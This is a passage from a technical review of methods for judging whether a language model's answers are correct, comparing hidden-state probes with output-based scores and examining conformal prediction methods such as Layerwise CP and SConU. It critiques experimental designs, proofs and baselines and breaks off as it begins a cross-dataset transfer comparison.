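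For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If the reference answer wasn't among a model's samples, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it. They then compared a linear probe with answer probability, length-normalised probability and P(True).

P(True) was the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and topic, but the probe ordered more pairs correctly in every one. The probe's relative lead over P(True) averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A relative lead of 40% would mean, for example, ordering 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. In the earlier Volvo B58 example, length-normalised probability did worst of the four scores, ordering only two of the eight pairs correctly.

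Adding the missing answers puts answer probability at a disadvantage, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a very low probability. Adding them doesn't automatically affect P(True), the score the researchers measured the lead against.

In 9% of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct wording had appeared and the reference answer's probability was below 0.01. How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong answers in the pool. A random score would put the correct answer first half the time against one wrong answer, but only about 1% of the time against a hundred.

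Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
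| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The benefit here is much smaller than one would expect from the 40%. Choosing by probe gave 1.4 more correct answers per 100 questions than choosing by probability. This comparison doesn't include P(True). Gemma had the largest lead in ordering pairs but gained only half a point in accuracy. A score picks a correct answer only if it ranks one above every wrong answer, and it can order many more pairs correctly without doing so more often. A real system couldn't get the result in the row with added answers, because it would have to know the correct answer to add it.

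### What the probe's lead leaves open

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions on the same four topics, while the three output scores used no labels. A detector such as LOS-Net, which learns from whole output distributions, would have been a closer comparison for the probe. Under the definition, a score must also beat every possible output score, and no experiment can try them all. If the probe had used the last layer, it would have been close to an output score, for the reasons given above.

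Gekhman and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and kept the one that did best on a small set of other questions. That probe reads a single hidden state and ignores how the state developed across layers, so the result also does not show that a layer trajectory is useful.

Each training question came with one right and one wrong answer, so a probe couldn't succeed through the common shortcut of learning which questions are hard. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, because otherwise the probe might learn whether the model can answer a question instead of which answer is right.

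The same procedure may have introduced another shortcut. The right answers were greedy responses that exactly matched the reference, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odder text. A probe could learn to favour tidy, standard wording, which the reference answers added to the test pools also have. Training a classifier on the text of the same answers would show how much this matters.

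### Giving the output score the same labels

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran the most direct test so far. They trained a classifier on each of five sources that don't require hidden states: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the model's probabilities and agreement between samples, and the prompt. Another classifier combined the five results. They then added a sixth input to the combined classifier, from a classifier trained on hidden states 70% of the way through the model, and measured the change in AUROC.

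In one task, the model had to recall catalogue numbers for computer attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an invented number. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The table shows the results when the output classifier for the multiple-choice questions also received the model's full response.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain |
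|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Adding the hidden states helped in every case, but a high AUROC from the hidden states alone didn't mean a large gain. They did best alone on the catalogue numbers, where they added almost nothing because the output classifier was already close to perfect. With Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same numbers could appear in the training and test data.

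Hidden states looked more useful when the output classifier was weaker. When Li and colleagues gave that classifier only the text of Llama's chosen option instead of the full response, the gain from adding hidden states on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Removing the probabilities and sample agreement also increased the gain, but made the combined classifier less accurate.

Even the gain of 0.039 doesn't prove that the output lacked the information, because the classifier received only summaries of the probabilities. One could recover the last hidden state from the whole distribution. Li and colleagues also read only one layer, so they can't say whether the last layer would have done as well or whether several layers would have done better.

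Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, found a similar pattern on a different problem. They predicted whether an irrelevant detail in a physics question, such as the laboratory's floor area, would lower the model's probability for the correct answer. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for next-token entropy after training on the same labels and 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the question. The probe's lead over entropy was 0.033, but the test had only 135 groups of questions, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.141.

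Information about the question can account for much of a probe's apparent gain from hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to log-probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683, a gain of 0.153. When the comparison also included question features, the gain fell to 0.053, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. The same probe also succeeded at choosing between two answers to one question. This is stronger evidence that hidden states help with ranking, because question features are the same for both answers and can't explain the result.

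The method of combining inputs also matters. Compressing thousands of hidden-state values together with a few output features can obscure the output features, as happened in earlier versions of the looped-model analysis. Li and colleagues avoided this by training one classifier per source and then combining their scores. They also checked that the combined output classifier was not appreciably worse than any of its parts. In Mishra and colleagues' test, nine output measurements together reached 0.705, less than the 0.727 for entropy alone, so the 0.067 gain from adding hidden states was measured against a weakened baseline.

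### Recall or truth

A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something merely correlated with it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use that association both to answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago and to answer wrongly that he was born there.

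To test this, they collected two models' answers to 12,293 factual prompts and divided the wrong ones into two groups by how much the output changed when they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. For Llama-3-8B, 16% of errors were associated, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects.

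The researchers then trained probes to separate each group from the correct answers. The table compares the AUROC of one of these probes, answer probability, and the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Score | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
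| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

With Llama, page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did, so much of the probe's success on those errors may come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors were much harder to detect, and the model's output distribution was about as concentrated for them as for correct answers. This helps explain why scores based on agreement miss errors that the model repeats confidently.

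The results support a limited version of the objection. The probe was unreliable on associated errors, but it still beat answer probability by 0.17 to 0.20, a wider margin than on the easier errors. That margin doesn't prove that the output lacked the information, because the probe was trained on labels and read the last layer, whose rescaled state could be recovered from the full output distribution. Some of the contrast between the groups also comes from how the researchers chose them, since they selected associated errors that depended on the subject about as strongly as correct answers did.

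Cheang and colleagues tested one answer per prompt and read the model's state before it wrote the answer. That state is the same for every candidate answer, so their experiment doesn't show whether a probe can rank rival answers. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did rank rival answers. Detecting a familiar subject couldn't have helped it, because all the answers in a pool concern the same subject. But the probe could still have been measuring how strongly the model associates the subject with each answer, rather than whether the answer is true.

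Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the labels used to train such probes. A classifier that can only choose between true and false may give a confident score to a sentence about an invented city, even though the model can't have any information about it. Across 16 models, some common probes did worse in some settings than asking the model. The researchers also object that the labels describe the world, not what the model has learned. This matters for claims about a model's knowledge, but less to a builder who only needs to predict whether an answer is right.

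### Controls for a fair comparison

The builder should train the output score on the same labelled answers as the layer score, with the same split between training and test questions and the same amount of tuning. If the layer score uses no labels, the output score shouldn't either. The builder should then apply both scores to the same test answers and estimate the uncertainty of the difference between them by repeatedly resampling whole questions.

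A series of classifiers can show where any gain comes from. Each one adds new inputs to those of the previous one.

| Classifier | New input | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | question text and subject | some questions are harder than others |
| Output | answer text, length, token probabilities, agreement between samples | the output helps beyond the question |
| Last layer | last hidden state at the answer | the output features left out something useful |
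| One earlier layer | the best layer, chosen on separate questions | an earlier layer holds the information in an easier form |
| All layers | the layer trajectory | the development across layers matters |

Only a gain in the last row supports using a trajectory score instead of an ordinary probe. Extra inputs can make a classifier worse if there are too few labels, so the lack of a gain doesn't prove that the layers contain nothing useful. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test with Qwen, reading the hidden states with a small neural network instead of logistic regression cut the gain from 0.029 to 0.005.

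To test ranking within a question, the builder should repeat the comparison using only pairs of answers to the same question, with hidden states read at the answer tokens. The question-only classifier cannot rank these pairs because it gives both answers the same score.

Answer length should be checked separately, since a token count rivalled or beat a layer score in Furuya and Tanimura's maths test. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this kind of check for prompt length. It predicts each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state from prompt length, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on what is left. A second probe uses prompt length alone, as a baseline that the first must beat. The same steps work for answer length but remove only linear effects, so comparing right and wrong answers with the same number of tokens is a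 stricter check.

The test answers should come from the model under study, but some benchmarks run the model over answers that somebody else wrote. Gekhman and colleagues warn that models often assign low probability to invented wrong answers, so a probe may learn to detect improbable text instead of errors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that using supplied text had inflated AUROCs by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used datasets. When they controlled for this, most established detectors fell close to chance. Two trained probes on late layers still reached 0.91 on one dataset, but on a harder one every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

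Finally, wrong labels can hide a real difference between scores or create a false one. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80, but 30% of the answers that exact matching labels wrong are actually correct. If these labelling errors are unrelated to the score, it will rank a correct answer labelled right above a correct answer labelled wrong only half the time, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71. In practice, exact matching rejects longer and less common wordings more often, which favours any score that ranks them low. A builder can check for this by hand-marking a sample of the answers labelled wrong, including some that each score ranked highly.

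## Turning a layer score into a prediction set

Choosing how many of the ranked answers to return requires a threshold. Split conformal prediction calibrates this threshold on held-out labelled questions, and it works with any output score or layer score.

### Choosing the threshold

The builder first fixes the model, the sampling method and the score, and then sets aside $N$ calibration questions with known answers. Let $R(a;x)$ be the reliability score of answer $a$ to question $x$, with higher values for more trustworthy answers. Each calibration question gets the nonconformity score of its best-scoring admissible answer:

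$$s_i = 1-\max_{a\ \text{admissible}} R(a;x_i)$$

A question with no admissible answer in its pool gets a score of infinity. The builder sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miscoverage and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question with answer pool $\mathcal{A}(x)$, the prediction set contains every answer whose own nonconformity is at or below the threshold:

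$$C(x)=\{a\in\mathcal{A}(x):\ 1-R(a;x)\le\hat q\}$$

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.40 and infinity. For a target of 20%, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.40. An answer to a new question needs a reliability of at least 0.60 to enter the set.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

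The proof is short. The new question has a nonconformity score too, although nobody can compute it without knowing the right answer. Under exchangeability, that score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $N+1$ among all the scores. It is at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

$$P(s_{N+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{N+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. If the threshold is finite and the new score is at or below it, the best admissible answer is in the set. In the example, this happens with probability at least 8/10.

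The last step requires the threshold to be finite. If the threshold and the new score are both infinite, the inequality is true but the set contains no admissible answer. Wang and colleagues omit this condition from their coverage proof.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. A system that always covers the 80 easy questions in a batch of 100 and covers half of the 20 hard ones reaches 90% overall. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that no method can promise exact coverage for each kind of question without further assumptions. Coverage also depends on which calibration questions the builder drew. With a 20% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 12 percentage points for sets of nine independent questions and about 1.3 for sets of 1,000.

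### From LI to a reliability score

Wang and colleagues leave this procedure unchanged and supply a new score for it. Their method, Layerwise CP (for conformal prediction), starts from LI, the sum over layers of how much the question raises an answer's log-probability. The scale of LI varies between questions and models, so they first rescale it within each pool of $M$ responses:

$$\widetilde{LI}_j=\frac{LI_j-\min_m LI_m}{\max_m LI_m-\min_m LI_m+\varepsilon}$$

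where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The response with the highest LI gets a value of about 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. They then average the rescaled values over all responses that give the same answer, and mix this average half and half with the answer's frequency $F(a)$:

$$R(a)=\tfrac12\,\overline{LI}(a)+\tfrac12\,F(a)$$

The equal weights come from earlier work on combining sampled answers. Tuning them instead requires a separate set of questions, because tuning on the calibration questions would make those questions look easier than new ones.

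In the earlier ten-response example, the model chose A six times, B three times and C once, and B was correct. Suppose the LIs of A, B and C are 4.0, 5.0 and 1.0.

| Answer | LI | Rescaled LI | Frequency | Combined score | Nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| B (correct) | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the system returns A and B, so the set covers the correct answer. LI alone would have ranked B first, but A's extra votes put it ahead. B would lead if LI's weight were above about 0.55. With a 40% target, the threshold drops to 0.33 and the set contains only A, the wrong answer.

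The rescaling makes each answer's score depend on which other answers the model gave. Suppose the tenth response had been another A instead of C. A would then have seven votes, but with C gone it would also have the lowest LI in the pool, so its rescaled LI would drop from 0.75 to 0 and its combined score from 0.675 to 0.35. B would still score 0.65, so the extra vote for A would remove A from the set and leave only B.

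When a pool contains only two option letters, the one with the higher LI always ranks first. It scores above 0.5 and the other scores below 0.5, even if their LIs are nearly equal and 19 of 20 responses chose the letter with the lower LI.

### Pools with no admissible answer

When a calibration pool has no admissible answer, Wang and colleagues keep the question and give it an infinite score, whereas some earlier methods discard it. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration pools have no admissible answer. A method that drops them and calibrates on the other 80 for 20% miscoverage will cover about 80% of the questions whose pools contain an admissible answer, but only about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all questions.

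Keeping the failed pools creates a risk floor, a miscoverage below which the method can't promise anything. If $m$ of the $N$ calibration pools fail, Wang and colleagues put the floor at $m/(N+1)$, which is 10% in the nine-question example. This is slightly too low. For a 10% target, $k$ is 9 and the ninth score is infinity, so the system returns every answer in every pool and the last step of the proof fails. A finite threshold requires

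$$\frac{m+1}{N+1}\le\alpha$$

or a target of at least 20% in the example. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, use a calibration rule that implies this stricter condition, although they also state the lower figure as their floor. With thousands of calibration questions the two are almost equal.

The floor depends heavily on what counts as correct. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to TriviaQA questions from Llama-3.1-8B and counted an answer as admissible if its similarity to the reference exceeded a cut-off. The table gives the share of pools with no admissible answer.

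| Similarity cut-off | 5 responses | 10 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.076 |

With ten responses, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the failures by 15. At a cut-off of 0.7, quadrupling the number of responses reduces the failures by less than half.

Hu and colleagues handle failed pools by splitting miscoverage into two parts:

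$$P(\text{miss})=P(\text{not sampled})+P(\text{filtered out}\mid\text{sampled})\,P(\text{sampled})$$

With ten responses and a cut-off of 0.6, the first part is 0.034. If the threshold then removes every admissible answer from 10% of the remaining pools, the total is 0.034 + 0.1 × 0.966 = 0.131. A builder can compare the two parts to decide whether to sample more responses or improve the score.

The filtering step is calibrated by scoring the reference answer of every calibration question, even if the model never produced it, so no score is infinite. This requires the extra assumption that these reference scores are exchangeable with the score of the best admissible answer the model samples for a new question. That assumption is doubtful for LI, since a reference answer in unusual wording could score much lower than the same answer in the model's own words.

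### Unanimous pools

Layerwise CP's rescaling can make the system reject an answer on which all ten responses agree. When every response gives the same option letter, all the responses have the same LI, so the numerator is zero and the rescaled LI is 0. The combined score is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, which gives a nonconformity of 0.5. This is above the example's threshold of 0.40, so the system returns an empty set, even though it accepts A with six votes out of ten.

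The coverage guarantee still holds because the calibration questions get the same treatment. If the model often gives the correct answer unanimously, many calibration scores will equal 0.5, and the threshold will probably rise to at least that level. A higher threshold also admits weaker answers from divided pools, so the sets can become larger than necessary.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether their code follows the formula in this case or makes an exception. The simplest exception would be to set the rescaled LI to 1, but that would give every unanimous answer a perfect score, including the confident errors that are missed when checking for agreement. Free-text answers are less affected, because ten responses with the same meaning usually differ in wording and therefore in LI. The average of their rescaled values then lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on how the ten LI values are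 spread, not on how high they are.

Output scores can have the same problem. Li, Hu and colleagues measure each response's uncertainty and its similarity to the other responses in standard deviations from the pool's average. Ten identical responses are all exactly average, so each gets a final score of 0.5, while the best response in a mixed pool can score higher.

A simple remedy for multiple-choice questions is to put all the options in the pool, whether or not the model sampled them. An option without votes has a frequency of 0 but still has an LI, which takes little computation for a single letter. If the unanimous answer has the highest LI of the four options, its rescaled LI is 1 instead of 0. If another option has a higher LI, the combined score falls, which is a useful warning that the model may be repeating an error. The risk floor also disappears, since every pool contains the right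 option.

### SConU and SConU-Pro

The main baseline for Layerwise CP comes from *SConU* (selective conformal uncertainty; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The baseline's reliability score is a weighted sum of an option's output probability and its frequency. *SConU* uses the probability alone for questions from a single subject, and the frequency alone when the subjects differ.

What SConU adds is a test that decides whether to answer at all. The program computes the predictive entropy $u$ of the new question and compares it with the entropies $u_i$ of the calibration questions:

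$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:u_i\ge u\}}{N+1}$$

A low $p$ means few calibration questions were as uncertain as the new question, and the system refuses to answer if $p$ is below a chosen level. For example, if three of nine calibration questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's, $p$ is (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4, and the system answers if the level is 0.2.

SConU-Pro counts a calibration question only if that question's prediction set, calibrated on all the others, contains the right answer. If none of the three questions meets this condition, $p$ falls to 0.1 and the system refuses. The most uncertain calibration questions are the most likely to fail the condition, so SConU-Pro tends to refuse more often.

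The level equals the target miscoverage. With a 30% target, SConU may therefore refuse up to 30% of new questions even when they come from the same source as the calibration questions. *SConU* claims to prove that SConU-Pro stays within the same limit, but the proof can't be right, because counting fewer calibration questions can only lower $p$. SConU-Pro therefore refuses at least as often as SConU and can exceed the limit. For both versions, miscoverage and set size are measured only on the questions that the system answered.

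The paper motivates the test partly with failures of ordinary conformal prediction within a single subject. On health questions from MMLU-Pro with Qwen-2-7B, average miscoverage over 100 random splits was 0.102 for a 10% target, and SConU lowered it to 0.094. But random splits of one dataset are exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee must hold on average. The standard deviation between splits was 0.029, close to the 0.027 expected from chance alone with 250 calibration and 250 test questions. An average over 100 splits can easily be off by 0.003, which is more than the reported excess of 0.002.

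### Results when the questions match

Wang and colleagues first checked Layerwise CP's miscoverage on MMLU-Pro and on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and averaged the results over 100 random splits. For targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, mean miscoverage across the models was 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% on MMLU-Pro, and 8.9%, 17.1% and 24.2% on MedMCQA. These figures come without a baseline or set sizes, and set sizes matter because a system can always lower its miscoverage by returning more answers.

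They then compared methods on MedMCQA, TriviaQA and CoQA, a collection of conversations about passages. Each table cell gives miscoverage and average set size for a 30% target. The entropy column uses predictive entropy for MedMCQA and semantic entropy for the other two datasets.

| Dataset and model | Entropy | SConU-Pro | Layerwise CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.246 / 1.84 | 0.232 / 1.70 | 0.226 / 1.63 |
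| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 / 1.76 | 0.227 / 1.64 | 0.221 / 1.58 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.229 / 2.46 | 0.215 / 2.30 | 0.192 / 1.98 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 / 2.39 | 0.209 / 2.24 | 0.187 / 1.92 |
| CoQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.238 / 2.58 | 0.223 / 2.42 | 0.226 / 2.09 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.234 / 2.50 | 0.220 / 2.36 | 0.221 / 2.03 |

Layerwise CP returned the smallest sets in every row. They were about 4% smaller than SConU-Pro's on MedMCQA and 14% smaller on the two free-text datasets. Miscoverage was slightly higher than SConU-Pro's on CoQA and lower elsewhere. Wang and colleagues expected a modest benefit here, because their main claim concerns cases where the calibration and test questions come from different subjects.

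The average again hides groups with worse coverage. Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by prediction-set size and reported miscoverage by group. On CoQA, this size-stratified figure was about 34% for both SConU-Pro and Layerwise CP, above the 30% target.

The miscoverage figures are puzzling. With thousands of calibration questions and no ties, miscoverage should be almost exactly 30%, as it was in *SConU*'s single-subject tests. Ties could explain part of the gap for option letters, because frequencies are multiples of 1/20 and the LI of a two-letter pool is always 0 or 1. Ties are a weaker explanation for free text, where LI varies continuously.

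The MedMCQA results are also hard to reconcile with the risk floor. For Qwen-2.5-14B, *SConU* reports a floor of 0.334 with ten responses per question, so about a third of the pools lacked the right option. Wang and colleagues followed the same sampling procedure with 20 responses and report a miscoverage of only 0.085 for the same model, which is possible only if the floor fell by about three quarters. *SConU* is also inconsistent with itself, since another of its tables shows that only 8% of MedMCQA pools failed after the researchers calibrated the number of responses.

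Set sizes from different papers are comparable only if the papers count answers in the same way. In *SConU*, the average set for TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-7B had 8.77 members when each response counted separately and 1.05 after responses with the same meaning were merged. Wang and colleagues report 2.30 for SConU-Pro with the same model and dataset, though the targets may differ.

### The missing comparisons

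Unlike the baselines, Layerwise CP subtracts a prompt without the question, reads all the layers, rescales within the pool, and adds frequency. Wang and colleagues tested these changes only together, so the smaller sets could come from any of them.

The most important missing test is a comparison of LI with its own last term, which is an output score. The results also omit LI without frequency, so they don't show how well LI ranks answers by itself.

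Min–max rescaling stretches small differences within a pool, which could help or harm any score. A fair baseline would therefore rescale each answer's output log-probability in the same way and mix it in equal parts with frequency. For one-letter answers, however, frequency is mostly a noisy estimate of the output probability, so this baseline would mostly count one signal twice. Layerwise CP may do better simply because LI and frequency make different mistakes. Comparing Layerwise CP with the last-layer version would show whether the second signal has to come from the earlier layers.

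The entropy baselines, predictive and semantic entropy, give one number per question, so a threshold applied directly to that number would keep either every answer in the pool or none. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they turned entropy into a score for individual answers. They say that all methods used the same pools and the same conformal procedure, but not whether SConU-Pro still abstained on some questions. If it did, the two methods' results cover different sets of questions.

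A builder can run all these tests on the sampled responses and per-layer log-probabilities that Layerwise CP already needs, changing only the final score and its threshold. Resampling whole questions would show whether a 4% difference in set size is larger than expected by chance.

### Other ways to combine layers with conformal prediction

Summing evidence over layers to obtain a nonconformity score predates large language models. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, did it for image classifiers. At each layer, their program finds the 75 training images whose internal representations are closest to that of the new image. It then counts how many of these neighbours have a different label from the candidate label $j$ and adds up the counts:

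$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\ell}\#\{i\in\Omega_\ell(x):\ y_i\ne j\}$$

where $\Omega_\ell(x)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\ell$ and $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$. With three layers and five neighbours per layer, an image might have 5, 4 and 1 neighbours labelled "panda". The nonconformity of "panda" is then 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. If all the other neighbours are school buses, the nonconformity of "school bus" is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10.

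The program compares each label's sum with the sums of 750 or more calibration images. The label's p-value is the share of calibration sums that are at least as large, and the program predicts the label with the highest p-value. Accuracy barely changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers. On distorted images and images from unknown classes, the highest p-value averaged below 10%, while the network's output probability was 20–50%.

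Like LI, this sum gives every layer the same weight, but it takes its evidence from labelled neighbours instead of the logit lens. The method suits a fixed list of labels that recur in the training data. It suits multiple-choice and free-text questions less well, because an option letter such as "B" means something different in every question and most free-text answers never recur.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compares a layer score with an output score in the same conformal procedure, a comparison missing from Layerwise CP. The procedure splits image descriptions written by models into single claims and keeps those whose score passes a threshold. It controls the average share of unsupported claims among those kept, rather than miscoverage.

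The layer score measures the similarity between a claim's hidden states in the last four layers and those in the eight layers before, on the assumption that hidden states drift more for unsupported claims. The output score is a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each claim. Across nine combinations of model and task, the layer score had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, and the output score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.82.

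Both scores met the error guarantee, but the layer score did so mainly by rejecting more. The table shows how often the program removed every claim in a description of an everyday scene.

| Model | Layer score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 0% |

An empty description counts as error-free, so meeting the guarantee isn't evidence that the score is good. The result shows that a plausible layer score can perform much worse than asking the model one extra question. It doesn't rule out LI, which measures something else.

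Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong calibration labels by flipping some at random. With LLaVA-1.5, the output score's rate of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 54% when 5% of the labels were flipped, and to 77% when 15% were. Errors stayed within the limit because the noise made the calibration claims look less reliable, which raised the threshold. Mislabeling bad answers as correct could have the opposite effect.

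Another design applies the threshold to a probe's confidence. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the prompt. The probe predicts which answer the model will give after reasoning step by step. If the confidence passes the threshold, the system returns the probe's prediction and skips the reasoning. Over 27 classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

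The probes predict the model's behaviour, not whether its answers are correct. Ashok and May found that the probes failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. For their threshold, they choose the lowest confidence level at which the probe was right on at least 90% of the validation examples that passed, rather than the conformal quantile. A search over many levels can find one that reaches 90% by chance, particularly if few examples pass, so the usual coverage proof doesn't apply.

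*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, describes a method for users who want one answer instead of a set. The system answers if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise declines. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass and computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It then chooses the highest threshold whose limit is within the target. For example, if 4 of 100 passing answers are wrong, the 95% limit is 8.9%, which meets a 10% target. This controls the error rate among the answers users see, whereas a prediction set with 10% miscoverage can still contain many wrong answers.

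All the correctness guarantees described here need labelled calibration questions. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates without labels by measuring how similar a response's text embedding is to those of the other responses. Its basic guarantee is that a new response will fall within the accepted range with a chosen probability. This guarantee concerns how typical the response is, so ten identical wrong answers would all pass.

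## Checking the ranking on new subjects, tasks and wording

A conformal threshold controls how many answers a system returns, but how useful those answers are depends on the ranking. A ranking that works on trivia may fail on medical questions, on another answer format or on questions full of typing errors. When the AUROC of a trained layer score falls on new questions, the cause may be the classifier or the hidden states, which need different fixes.

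### Reader failure and signal loss

In a reader failure, the hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones, but along a different direction from the one the classifier learned. In a signal loss, the hidden states of right and wrong answers overlap, so retraining the classifier doesn't help.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. On trivia questions, right answers lie near (1, 0) and wrong ones near (−1, 0), so a probe learns the weights (1, 0) and ranks them perfectly. If right medical answers lie near (0, 1) and wrong ones near (0, −1), the trivia probe scores them all near zero and ranks them at chance. This is a reader failure, because the hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones, and a new probe with the weights (0, 1) would rank them perfectly. If right and wrong medical answers all lie near (0, 0) instead, the signal is lost.

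Training on dataset A and testing on dataset B shows whether a score transfers, but not why it fails. Training and testing on B shows whether the signal is still there. If $U_{A\to B}$ is the AUROC after training on A and testing on B, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$U_{A\to A}-U_{A\to B}=\underbrace{(U_{A\to A}-U_{B\to B})}_{\text{signal loss}}+\underbrace{(U_{B\to B}-U_{A\to B})}_{\text{reader failure}}$$

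For example, suppose a probe trained on A scores 0.85 on A and 0.60 on B, while a probe trained on B scores 0.80 on B. The first probe's score drops by 0.25, of which 0.05 is signal loss (0.85 − 0.80) and 0.20 is reader failure (0.80 − 0.60). This split is only an estimate, because the probe trained on B can also do badly if B has too few labels or if the signal has moved to another layer.

LI, CoE and token entropy have no learned weights, so they can't have a reader failure in this sense. But they assume a fixed direction, which can reverse, as CoE's did.

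### Nineteen features on seven datasets

The group that built SIVR ran the broadest transfer test so far. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of linear probe on 19 features of five models. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Each question had only one response, so the test doesn't cover ranking rival answers to the same question.

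The table shows eight of the features. The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt rather than to the tokens the model has already written. Internal variance combines SIVR's two measures of spread across the layers with token entropy. The same-dataset column averages results across all five models, while the other two columns are for Qwen-3-8B only.

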